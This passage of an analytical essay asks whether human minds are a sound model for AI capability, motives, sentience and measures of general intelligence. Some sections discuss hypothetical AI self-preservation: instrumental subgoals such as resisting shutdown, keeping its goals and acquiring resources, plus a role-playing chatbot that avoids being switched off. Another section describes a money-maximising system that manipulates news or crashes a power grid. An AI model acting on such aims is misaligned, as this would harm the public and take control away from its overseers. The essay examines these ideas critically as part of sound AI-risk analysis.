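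Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from the work of Ilyas and colleagues that the classifiers respond reasonably, by an alien reasoning process. This is right insofar as the classifiers use patterns that do predict the label. But the altered picture still shows a panda, so "gibbon" is the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues could accept everything Ilyas and colleagues found and still maintain that a classifier misled in this way has not learned the concept of a panda, because the patterns it relies on can change while the animal stays the same. Those findings do refute the stronger view that the classifier has learned nothing of value about pandas.

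Chilson and Schwitzgebel also compare these errors to optical illusions. People persistently see two equal lines as unequal, yet nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a classifier's bizarre mistake does not on its own show that it has little intelligence. The comparison is effective against anyone who thinks one absurd error is enough to show a lack of intelligence, since people would also fail that test.

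The comparison with optical illusions does not show that image classifiers are intelligent, or that their errors are as harmless as ours. Somebody who suspects an illusion can measure the lines, while a simple classifier has no second way to check its answer. Attackers can also produce adversarial images, and an image made to fool one network often fools others. A sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign is dangerous however well the car recognises other signs. A fair judgement of competence would therefore depend on how often the errors occur, how much harm they do and whether the system can correct them, with the human error rate under similar conditions for comparison.

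### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In chess, a machine's unfamiliar methods can produce better results than human ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and its network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones. For each comparison they searched for another list of numbers, v, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step t:

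v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t

The plus sign marks the preferred continuation and the minus sign marks an inferior one. If the plan worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They chose the v whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at or near zero, and treated it as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were useless for the purpose. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar to people. Schut and colleagues first tested whether examples of each concept could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts were not consistently better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both checks.

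In one example, White has a strong attack on the black king. Most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero moves its queen back to start regrouping on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 preprint gives these scores:

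| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each score is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one more correct answer out of 16. The percentages correspond to a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 52 after it. No grandmaster practised on unrelated positions for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, is more cautious and states only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

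One player described a new idea from AlphaZero as "not natural" because it involved advancing a pawn in front of White's own king. AlphaZero also gives less weight than people do to the value of individual pieces, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Some human habits make sense only for players with human limits. A grandmaster who is winning may simplify the position to avoid a mistake when tired or short of time, but AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to finish quickly.

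Teaching players AlphaZero's concepts did not always work. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, but failed to find the right move in a later puzzle on the same concept. The concept involved gaining space at the expense of pieces and the king's safety, which human players learn to protect early. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but rejected it.

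The study therefore gives modest evidence that people can learn part of a superhuman skill even when it conflicts with their own principles. It does not measure how large that part is. The researchers selected concepts that a weaker program could learn and discarded the others for several reasons, so the 97.6 per cent is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn.

### Does superhuman AI need human-like mechanisms?

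On the mechanism reading of the necessity claim, AI must work by human-like mechanisms before it can be superhuman. This is false for chess, unless the mechanisms are described so broadly that the claim is no longer interesting. AlphaZero and a grandmaster both consider possible moves and judge the resulting positions, but AlphaZero learned to do so without human examples, searches far more positions than a person can, and often evaluates them differently. Buckner also mentions DeepMind's AlphaFold, which surpassed specialists who had spent their careers on predicting how proteins fold. He suggests that it may have done so by using patterns too intricate for human intuition.

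These are still narrow tasks. A defender of the mechanism reading could argue that scientific research as a whole requires abilities that chess does not, such as distinguishing causes from correlations or combining familiar ideas in new ways. Buckner leaves open whether neural networks can acquire these abilities. But even if research requires them, a machine may not need them in their human form. A superhuman scientist would need to reason about causes, just as a calculator needs to add, but in both cases the human procedure may be only one of several that work.

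The human concepts found in AlphaZero's network are the best evidence that superhuman systems will resemble us. They suggest that a difficult problem can lead very different learners to some of the same ideas, so a superhuman scientist might share many of ours. Language models are even more likely to share them, because they learn from human writing. Some resemblance between human and superhuman thought is therefore probable, but none of the evidence here suggests that superhuman intelligence requires human-like mechanisms.

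## Does the human model mislead about what an advanced AI would want or feel?

People may accept that a machine can beat them at chess by unfamiliar methods and still expect it to gloat about winning. In stories about advanced AI, machines take revenge for mistreatment, feel proud of their superiority or show gratitude to their makers. Mistakes about motives could matter more than mistakes about skill, because they affect whether people think a superhuman machine would be dangerous and whether they think it could be wronged.

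### Why people project their own motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky's draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) gives an evolutionary explanation for why people in every known culture feel joy, anger, fear and disgust. If a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only 1 person in 1,024 (1/2^10) would have all ten. Natural selection can hardly favour a trait that so rarely works, so complex traits evolve only from parts that nearly the whole species already has.

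Our ancestors' only intelligent rivals were other humans, whose behaviour they could predict by imagining themselves in the rival's place. This works because human minds have much the same design. But people can do it with anything they regard as intelligent, and they will arrive at a prediction even if its mind is designed differently from theirs.

A machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry that makes humans vengeful or gives them a sense of fairness. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument that an overworked AI would turn on humanity out of bitterness, although it agrees that AI is likely to wipe us out. Someone who would be bitter after years of unpaid work can easily imagine an AI reacting the same way.

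Even an alien might be easier to predict than an AI. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring. If its species were social, it might also resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. Spite, pride and gratitude seem to belong with the social motives, so an AI would have to get them from a source other than social evolution.

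People can project human preferences onto other minds even when they try to reason about what those minds would want. Yudkowsky describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. If challenged, he might reply that the insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, so the reply assumes the human preference at an earlier step.

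Yudkowsky also cites Barrett and Keil's Uncomp experiment, but the experiment tested whether students gave the imaginary supercomputer human limits, not human desires. His account of projected motives therefore depends mainly on the evolutionary argument and examples from fiction. It explains why people would project motives but can't show how often they are wrong to do so. In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, the philosopher Mike Dacey likewise argues that interpreting animals as we interpret people is a mental shortcut, and that only testing can show when it fails.

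### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky expects the human model to fail with AI because so many kinds of mind could exist. He imagines a map of them all, on which humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all living things. AIs could be anywhere on the rest of the map, and two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. The idea goes back at least to Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper on "the structure of the space of possible minds", which *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) cites.

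Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us only because we compare them within the human range. Their brains had the same types of neuron in the same layers, and an observer might not have been able to tell whose brain was whose.

The map shows that intelligence does not guarantee human motives. But developers do not choose minds from the map at random, so it does not show that human motives are unlikely in the AIs people will build. Even if only a few of the possible minds have human motives, developers could aim for those few.

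In a reply printed with Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Colin Allen criticises Yudkowsky for skipping straight to a superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would get there. Engineers modify designs they have inherited, then test and refine them, so Allen says we would need to know which designs they are starting from to assess the risks. Yudkowsky does warn against predictions about what "AIs" in general will want. He thinks the task is to pick out a specific design that we have grounds to expect will have good effects.

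### Intelligence and final goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Some people expect instead that a superintelligence would have good motives simply because it is intelligent. They assume that a mind able to cure every disease would see that some goals are pointless. If the thesis is right, such a mind could still devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

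The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and considered him irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being who understood them, a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

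Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis. It argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, second that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and third that the same is true of any superintelligence humans could build, directly or indirectly.

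Beyond these arguments about what is possible, Bostrom claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down. But language models learn from human writing, and that method may make it easier to build a machine that talks like a person than one whose only goal is to count sand.

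If intelligence does not determine goals, then knowing what a machine could do is not enough to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky uses the name "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect it to unless it has a reason to bake one. It is the same mistake to argue that AI will destroy us, or that it will cure our diseases, just because it could.

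### Subgoals without emotions

Bostrom thinks we can still predict something about a superintelligence whose final goal we don't know. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same subgoals. He discusses five:

- staying in existence
- keeping their present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
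- acquiring resources

An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can calculate more if nobody switches it off, and more still with extra computers.

None of this requires human feelings. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for these subgoals because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do so. A machine could resist being switched off for the same kind of reason, without fearing death.

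However, the thesis holds only if the agent's goal concerns the future and the subgoal's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Bostrom himself says that agents that cannot easily gather and use resources, or that have equally powerful competitors, may often find that acquiring more is not worthwhile.

### Is the rational agent a human in disguise?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky remove human emotions from their picture of AI, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that they do not remove enough. Technical studies of AI risk usually assume a rational agent, which has preferences about how the world turns out and chooses its actions accordingly. In the standard theory, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

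EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here o stands for each possible outcome, P(o | a) is its probability if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. Economists and mathematicians developed this model as an idealisation of human decision-making. Drexler says it leaves out the content of a human mind, including its values and limits, but keeps the mind's role in guiding decisions.

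Bostrom described human minds as a small cluster among possible minds. Drexler replies that mind-like systems are themselves "a tiny cluster" among possible intelligent systems. He thinks writers on AI often carry over assumptions from biology, for example that an advanced AI will be a distinct individual, exist continuously, learn from its own experience and pursue goals in the outside world. Animals have to do these things to survive, but software can learn from data that thousands of machines have collected, run only when someone needs it, and stop when its task is complete.

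Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. More intelligence would improve the translation without giving the system a wider goal. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's own thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a small task that ends soon, and such a task gives it no reason to seize resources. Requiring the system to be rational in the technical sense doesn't give it a reason either, because even a system that never does anything counts as rational, since it never makes inconsistent choices.

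Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. Suppose an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It might make them, count them again, and then build better instruments to check the count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Unless using more resources counts against it, it has no reason to stop. So even a task with a small goal needs limits on time and cost. Drexler expects practical tasks to have these limits, since customers do not want to pay for endless checking. This seems right for translation, but it is less clear for an instruction such as "keep this company profitable".

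Another reply to Drexler is that goal-seeking systems may appear even if nobody needs to build them. Drexler accepts much of this. He notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors, and he treats the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a concern. People may also choose to build agents because they are useful. In one of his examples, someone gives a system access to the internet and trains it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. The system might find that it could profit by betting against a company and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

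The human origin of the rational-agent model does not make it wrong. Arithmetic may have begun with people counting on their fingers, but it works for other things too. The model is a reasonable one for any system that chooses its actions for their long-term effects, whether because of its training or its instructions. Applying it to every intelligent system without checking for this would be anthropocentric bias, and Drexler is right to object to that.

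### Why would a machine want our habitat?

Removing human motives from the picture can also lead to mistakes. The software developer Zeljko Svedic argues that a machine would not want our habitat and so would not conflict with us. His argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Living things come into conflict when they need the same habitat.
2. A machine does not need what makes the Earth a good habitat for us, such as air, food and a mild climate.
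3. A machine would therefore not want the Earth.
4. So it would have no reason to conflict with us.

The second step is reasonable and corrects a real error, because a machine does not need farmland to feed itself. The third step does not follow from it without the further premise that a machine could want the Earth only as a place to live. People who flood a valley to generate electricity do not want to live there, but the valley's animals still lose their habitat.

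Bostrom's discussion of resources shows why this premise is doubtful. With advanced enough technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal. It might build computers, backup copies or defences even if it cared only about one small region of space. Bostrom therefore rejects an argument much like Svedic's, that people often accumulate wealth for status, which a superintelligence without rivals would have no use for, so it might need only modest resources. He adds that human beings are themselves physical resources, and might also be a threat to the machine.

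Svedic could reply, correctly, that there is far more matter and energy in space than on Earth. But the Earth's resources would be the closest to a machine built here, and taking them would not stop it from taking others later. The reply would work better for a machine with a modest goal, or one that could leave more easily than it could overcome human resistance. Svedic's conclusion may be true of some machines, but the argument fails as a general reassurance because Svedic treats the human reasons for wanting the Earth as the only possible ones.

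If Anyone Builds It describes a similar overcorrection, which it calls "mechanomorphism", where people expect an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. An example is the fear that an AI will carry on with its task until humanity is dead, without realising that we wanted something else. An AI that was good at predicting the world would know what its operators had meant, but the book's concern is that it would not care.

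### When human comparisons are sound

Human comparisons are more reliable when something connects the machine to humans. The clearest case in Bostrom's paper is a detailed computer copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the person copied, although copying errors or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models have a weaker connection, since they learn from an enormous amount of human text rather than copying a brain. In that text people boast, apologise, bear grudges and thank each other, and some of this very likely appears in what the models write.

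Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose a way to describe such behaviour without assuming that the model has human characteristics. Their simpler account is that a chatbot plays a character, as an actor might. Their more nuanced account is that it is a "superposition" of many possible characters. The opening of a conversation might suit a patient teacher, a bored clerk or a liar, and what follows changes how likely each one is. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that the idea of role play lets people use human terms for these systems "with a degree of impunity".

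On the role-play account, a chatbot may write that it dreads being switched off because the character it is playing would say so. This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot is afraid, but the statement still matters if the chatbot can also act, because a system playing a character who avoids being switched off might take the steps that character would take.

Recent studies suggest that how closely AI resembles people varies from one question to another. AI advisers nearly matched human ones in the 2026 study of donations, whereas GPT-4o's choices in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* differed from the average person's. Neither study shows what, if anything, the models want. Comparing a model to a person may work for ordinary conversation, but it is a weaker guide to what the model will do in situations that human writing rarely describes, or after further training that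 rewards only results. Drexler also points out that a system can acquire human-like skills without human-like goals.

Building AI that thinks as we do leads to a dilemma, although it may therefore seem safer. We can see this by imagining an AI that performs almost every task at least as well as a competent human.

- *It works much as we do inside.* People could then use their knowledge of themselves to understand it. But it would also be easy to improve, because its owners could run it faster, give it more memory and copy its best ideas to thousands of other instances. It might soon be far beyond us, which would leave little time to correct any mistakes in its motives.
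- *It works very differently inside.* People could not then interpret its thoughts by comparison with their own. They could learn its habits by watching it, but those habits might change in new circumstances. It would be hard to make such a system want what we want, or to know whether we had succeeded.

A real system could fall between the two cases, resembling us in some respects and not in others, as language models seem to. We may also be able to understand an unfamiliar system by studying how it works. Engineers understood the code of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although it did not think like a human player. But Deep Blue was a narrow program that people had written by hand, and a network that has trained itself to do almost everything would be much harder to understand. The dilemma shows that making an AI more human-like could reduce one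 danger and increase another, though it does not prove that either kind of AI would end badly.

### Could an unfamiliar mind suffer?

Deep Blue also shows that a machine can pursue a goal without the feelings that help a human pursue it. It had no passion for chess and took no pleasure in winning. A human player who lost interest in chess would soon play worse, but Deep Blue's method of choosing moves did not depend on interest. A much more capable AI might likewise overcome obstacles and persist for months without feeling anything.

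This matters for moral status, which is whether a being's interests count for their own sake. Many people think they count only if the being is sentient, meaning it can have feelings such as pain and pleasure. In animals, intelligence is some evidence of sentience, because the two seem to occur together in creatures with bodies and needs somewhat like ours. Even an octopus has to find food, find its way around and mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered, because it lacks this shared biology and gets its goals from its makers.

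The usual evidence could therefore lead us to see feelings in a brilliant AI that has none, or to miss them in one that lacks the signs we recognise because it has no face to wince with or injured leg to protect. Asking the AI would not settle the matter. A language model trained on countless descriptions of pain could describe pain convincingly without feeling any. Its developers could also train it to deny having feelings, whether or not it had them.

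Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that if intelligence or the ability to reason matters morally in itself, a highly intelligent AI could deserve moral concern even if its abilities were nothing like ours, and we should not dismiss it for being strange. But if intelligence matters only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience or membership of a moral community, we should hesitate to extend that concern, because an AI may be intelligent without having the other trait. Which view is right is an ethical question that tests of an AI's abilities cannot settle.

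## Is human intelligence general enough to be the standard?

Many of the mistakes described so far come from treating people as the standard for minds that may be very unlike ours. One way to avoid them would be to measure intelligence without reference to people, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do with universal intelligence, the score introduced earlier.

### A measure without people

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula given earlier puts each part of it into mathematics:

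Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can be a program or a person pressing buttons, and each task, μ, is an environment such as a maze or a game. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. The environment also supplies the goal by sending the agent rewards. The expected total reward, V(π, μ), is at most 1.

An environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), falls quickly as K(μ), the length of its shortest description, increases. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. We multiply reward by weight for every environment a computer could simulate, and Σ means that we add up the results.

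The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition.

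The score agrees with some common judgements. Deep Blue would do very badly because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter expected a much cruder program to score higher by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because this helps at least a little in almost every environment. But they wondered whether a person's score would be all that high compared with some machine-learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

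Nobody can settle this by calculating the scores. To find K for an environment, we would have to show that no program shorter than the one we have describes it. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so we can keep finding shorter descriptions without knowing whether we have found the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that it is hard to build a practical test from it.

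### The choice of reference machine

Even a perfect calculation would depend on an arbitrary choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. Suppose that a maze takes 3 bits to describe and a card game takes 6 on one machine, and that these lengths are reversed on another. Ann gets the full reward in the maze and nothing at cards, and Bob does the opposite. If we count only these two environments, Ann scores 1/8 and Bob 1/64 on the first machine, and their scores are reversed on the second.

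Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be without that restriction. Their method works for any behaviour that a computer could follow, including doing nothing:

1. Construct an environment in which an agent that ever does anything gets no reward from then on.
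2. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.
3. An agent that does nothing now scores almost as high as any agent can.

They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to 0 on another machine where some other agent scores close to 1.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, so the proof does not show that a sensible choice of machine would rank an idle agent above a person. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that programs for the new machine translate easily into programs for some ordinary machine, but the choice of ordinary machine would then be arbitrary. Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric". This is true of the formula, but deciding which machines are reasonable currently depends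 on human judgement.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another objection. Almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few to write the rules of chess in any ordinary programming language. An agent could therefore get an excellent score without being good at the complicated problems that people most want a superintelligence to solve.

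### No Free Lunch

Any measure of general intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others, because no learning method is better than the others on every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version of this result, the No Free Lunch theorem, in 1997. Their version is about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem.

Suppose an island has red, blue and white berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules about which kinds are safe. A forager who learns whether the red and blue berries are safe can eliminate six of the rules. The remaining two differ on the white berries, so any prediction about them is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all eight rules, every method of prediction is therefore right exactly half the time, so an expert botanist does no better than someone who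 tosses a coin.

The result depends on treating all eight rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that berries on the same island tend to be alike. The two rules that make all three kinds the same have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. If the red and blue berries are both safe, the white ones are now safe with probability 3/4. A forager who expects such patterns to continue will be right two-thirds of the time overall, and one who bets against them one-third of the time.

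The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but our universe has particular physical laws and does not present problems in that way. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best for every conceivable problem, but not one that works well on nearly every problem we are likely to meet. It does not establish whether human intelligence is such a method.

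### Chollet's case for a human standard

Chollet thinks human intelligence is not general enough to be the standard. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for conditions such as those of the East African savanna, yet people can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. But even a very fit person would die at once on Venus. In his view, human thought can also handle conditions far outside those in which it evolved, but it is still specialised compared with everything a mind could do.

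His examples include multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head and finding one's way around a four-dimensional space. The clearest is a puzzle about connecting points on a page. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, perhaps because it resembles finding their way on the ground. But when they have to find the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point, even though the goal is just as easy to state.

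Chollet also objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In a human, great skill at a game is evidence of a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a program may have acquired the skill in a way that would not help it with anything else.

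Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two players start a new card game with the same knowledge, and one plays well after 10 games while the other needs 1,000, the faster learner is more intelligent at tasks of this kind. A fair comparison must account for what each learner already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the test was from that practice. Chollet designed a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to meet these conditions. The puzzles assume only knowledge that he thinks humans have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

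Chollet considers human intelligence specialised, and his argument for using it as the standard depends on that view. If no intelligence is universal, we can only measure intelligence over some chosen range of tasks. No range is correct in itself, and he believes the tasks relevant to humans are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

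The argument is stronger for choosing tasks that matter to humans than for measuring machines against human performance. People build the tests, so the tests will reflect what people care about. But people also care about tasks they don't do well. Biologists, for example, can check the accuracy of a predicted protein structure against laboratory measurements without comparing it with a human's prediction. Comparison with humans is most useful where there is no such independent check, or where we want to know whether a machine could do a person's job. Chollet allows that machines might have a broader range than ours, and presents his conclusion as a practical one for the present.

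### A test based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to turn the human standard into a test. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many different mental tests vary together. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The table gives the results for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

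| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
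| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives the same two totals. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its 57 points should not be taken as the level of the best systems of late 2026. The test describes tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions, so graders have some discretion and could arrive at different scores.

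Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score can be misleading. A system could score 90 in total with a zero for long-term memory storage, and they say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores, which avoids some of the problems with a single scale.

Reporting the ten scores separately does not settle whether these are the right abilities to test in a machine. The list describes how abilities vary among humans. Chollet, who supports a human standard, had warned against using such lists as a strict template for AI. He also thought that tests of general ability should leave out skills that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. The same objection seems to apply to general knowledge and much of mathematics. Together these three areas account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points and 18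 of GPT-4's 27, so Chollet would probably consider both totals too high.

The test could instead be too strict about memory. A language model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a very long record of earlier work, and use a search engine to check facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Objecting only that people do not remember things this way would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that rereading uses a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. That is a claim about results, which researchers can test. If a machine with good notes could do those tasks as well as a person with a good memory, a score of zero for memory would describe a difference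 from humans more than a lack of ability.

### Are humans general?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denies that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and three co-authors then set out their position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the best example of it.

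Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate the limits of human intelligence with Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He would lose to a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at chess. They think we "feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

Chess does show that a human limit can go unnoticed until something exceeds it. Before strong programs existed, nobody could have said how far the best human play fell short of what was possible. But generality concerns how many things people can do, rather than how well they do one of them, and Carlsen can also learn to cook or speak another language. Chollet's examples are better evidence of a limited range, because in the longest-route puzzle people fail to apply an ability they already have to a task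 that looks almost the same.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis objects that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. A patient person with unlimited paper could indeed work through any computer program by hand. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited storage could run any program too, so this kind of generality does not distinguish people from machines we would call narrow. Working through a program by hand also shows only that a person can follow it, which is much easier than discovering it.

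Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are limited. This would be true even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious. In the berry example, six yes-or-no features, such as whether a berry is shiny, give 64 kinds of berry and 2^64 possible rules about which are safe. Considering one rule every second would take about 585 billion years.

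But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. Counting them as equal to the useful ones repeats the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorem. The argument from finite time and memory shows only that humans are not universal, and Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence suggests he would agree. The argument does not show how many *useful* problems are beyond us, which matters much more for what a superintelligence could do.

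### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Like Chollet, they care more about learning than about existing skill, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against humans. Separately, they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones.

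The proposal improves on many definitions of AGI because it explicitly includes abilities that humans lack, but it keeps the human standard. Half of the definition is still about exceeding people at what people do, and usefulness presumably means usefulness to us. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined and describe the human half in two ways, as "any task humans can do" in the formal definition and, in the paper's summary, as anything *important* we can do, which is a much easier target.

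Measuring intelligence by learning speed also requires us to choose tasks. One system might learn languages in an hour and surgery in a year, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, we would have to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions because nobody can assess them, but theirs would need a list of tasks and weights before anyone could apply it.

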